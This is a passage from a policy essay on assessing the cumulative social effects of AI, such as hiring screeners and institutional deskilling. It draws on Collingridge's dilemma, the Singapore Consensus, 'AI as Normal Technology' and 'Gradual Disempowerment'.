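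On society as a whole, the Consensus sets these priorities, among others:

- understand AI's diffuse effects on matters such as work, education and equality, and find out what governments and companies can do about them;
- monitor groups of AI agents and give agents identities that investigators can trace;
- measure how far AI is automating AI research;
- develop shared systems for reporting incidents.

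The first of these comes closest to addressing compound effects, but it is also the vaguest. Much of the summary covers research priorities for seven policy areas, none of which is about jobs, schools or culture. The area called "AI agents in the economy" deals with whether agents are reliable and secure. The document also leaves policy out of its scope, so it doesn't make anyone responsible for adding up the effects.

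### Could anyone have predicted the effect?

Defenders of today's assessments can reply that nobody can foresee how millions of people will adapt to a new technology, so assessors shouldn't be blamed for failing to. David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

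An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that the consequences of AI interacting with complex human institutions are impossible to predict, but that researchers can map and study them as they happen.

This is a fair defence of an assessor who looked and guessed wrong. It doesn't excuse failing to record how people refused requests before the assistant was released, because collecting that baseline requires no prediction. Some compound effects are also predictable enough to test for. Anyone with access to two screeners can give them the same thousand applications before release and count how many both reject.

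Collingridge advised choosing technologies and decisions that are easy to correct later. An assessor could follow this advice by asking how hard it would be to stop using the system after five years. If the diaries showed a problem with its screener, a hospital that had kept some recruiters reading applications could switch it off much more easily than one that had dismissed them all.

### Slow adoption and weakening institutions

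Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from it. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, since owners first had to rebuild them around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI could increase inequality or concentrate power. They expect adoption to be slow enough for institutions to respond as problems appear, and want policy to make society more resilient.

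The Singapore Consensus contains evidence for both sides. Revenue from the most advanced models grew by more than 400% in a year, yet an estimated 6.8 billion people still don't use generative AI, and safety concerns are discouraging businesses from adopting it. How fast AI spreads also depends on the product. A hospital may take years to reorganise recruitment, but an email assistant can reach millions of offices through a software update that requires no reorganisation.

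*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that slow change could be dangerous in itself. On its account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. If AI takes over the work, that second protection weakens. For example, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to respond to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. The systems also affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. People could lose influence this way through a series of small steps, even if no AI system seeks power.

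One of their mechanisms applies to the city's hiring market. Employers who expect software to take over junior work may stop training juniors before the software is good enough to do it. People may stop studying for those jobs too, which gives employers another reason to automate.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, waiting for institutions to adapt is risky because AI may be weakening those same institutions. Suppose that each year an employment agency hands software a tenth of the work its staff still do. Each annual review would show only a modest change, but after seven years staff would be doing less than half the work (0.9⁷, or 48%). If the software then began to make serious mistakes, the agency might not have enough experienced staff left to notice. Collingridge's advice has the same problem, since a decision is easy to correct only while somebody still has the knowledge and authority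 to correct it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue for these mechanisms but don't measure how strong they are. Pensioners are an obvious counterexample, because they do little paid work and still have a lot of political influence. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the states that pay pensions still depend on people who work. Their claim that disempowerment could be permanent, and could even lead to human extinction, needs much more evidence than their claim that institutions can gradually lose skills without noticing.

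They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether institutions learn faster than they lose the ability to act, and cumulative assessment offers a way to find out. A government could treat an agency's competence as the thing to protect and test every year whether staff can still decide a sample of difficult cases without software. It could then compare the results with those from the first year, not just the year before. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the scores should not decline.

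### Time and paperwork

Broad assessments can be slow and very long. Wedeking (2025), a critic of how judges have applied the American environmental law, notes that the impact statement for the 88-mile Utah railway ran to 3,600 pages. The Supreme Court complained that agencies afraid of lawsuits were writing longer statements and taking more time to finish them. Consultation adds to the work. When the Council on Environmental Quality asked for comments on withdrawing its regulations, it received about 108,385, of which some 90,123 were form letters and only about 457 were unique.

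But the opponents of the railway went to court over what those 3,600 pages had left out, so a long assessment does not necessarily have a broad scope. According to Wedeking, much of the length came from judges who kept finding another effect or alternative that an agency should have examined. A city could avoid some of this by deciding in advance which indicator to follow and starting a full investigation only when that indicator passes the first limit.

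An overloaded agency might also use AI to write its assessments and read the comments, and its staff would then lose the expertise that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. This is another reason not to give every employer the whole task. Twenty employers who each studied the entire hiring market would do the same work twenty times, and city officials would have twenty reports to read. If the city did the study once, each employer would only have to hand over its records and have its recruiters read their random tenth.
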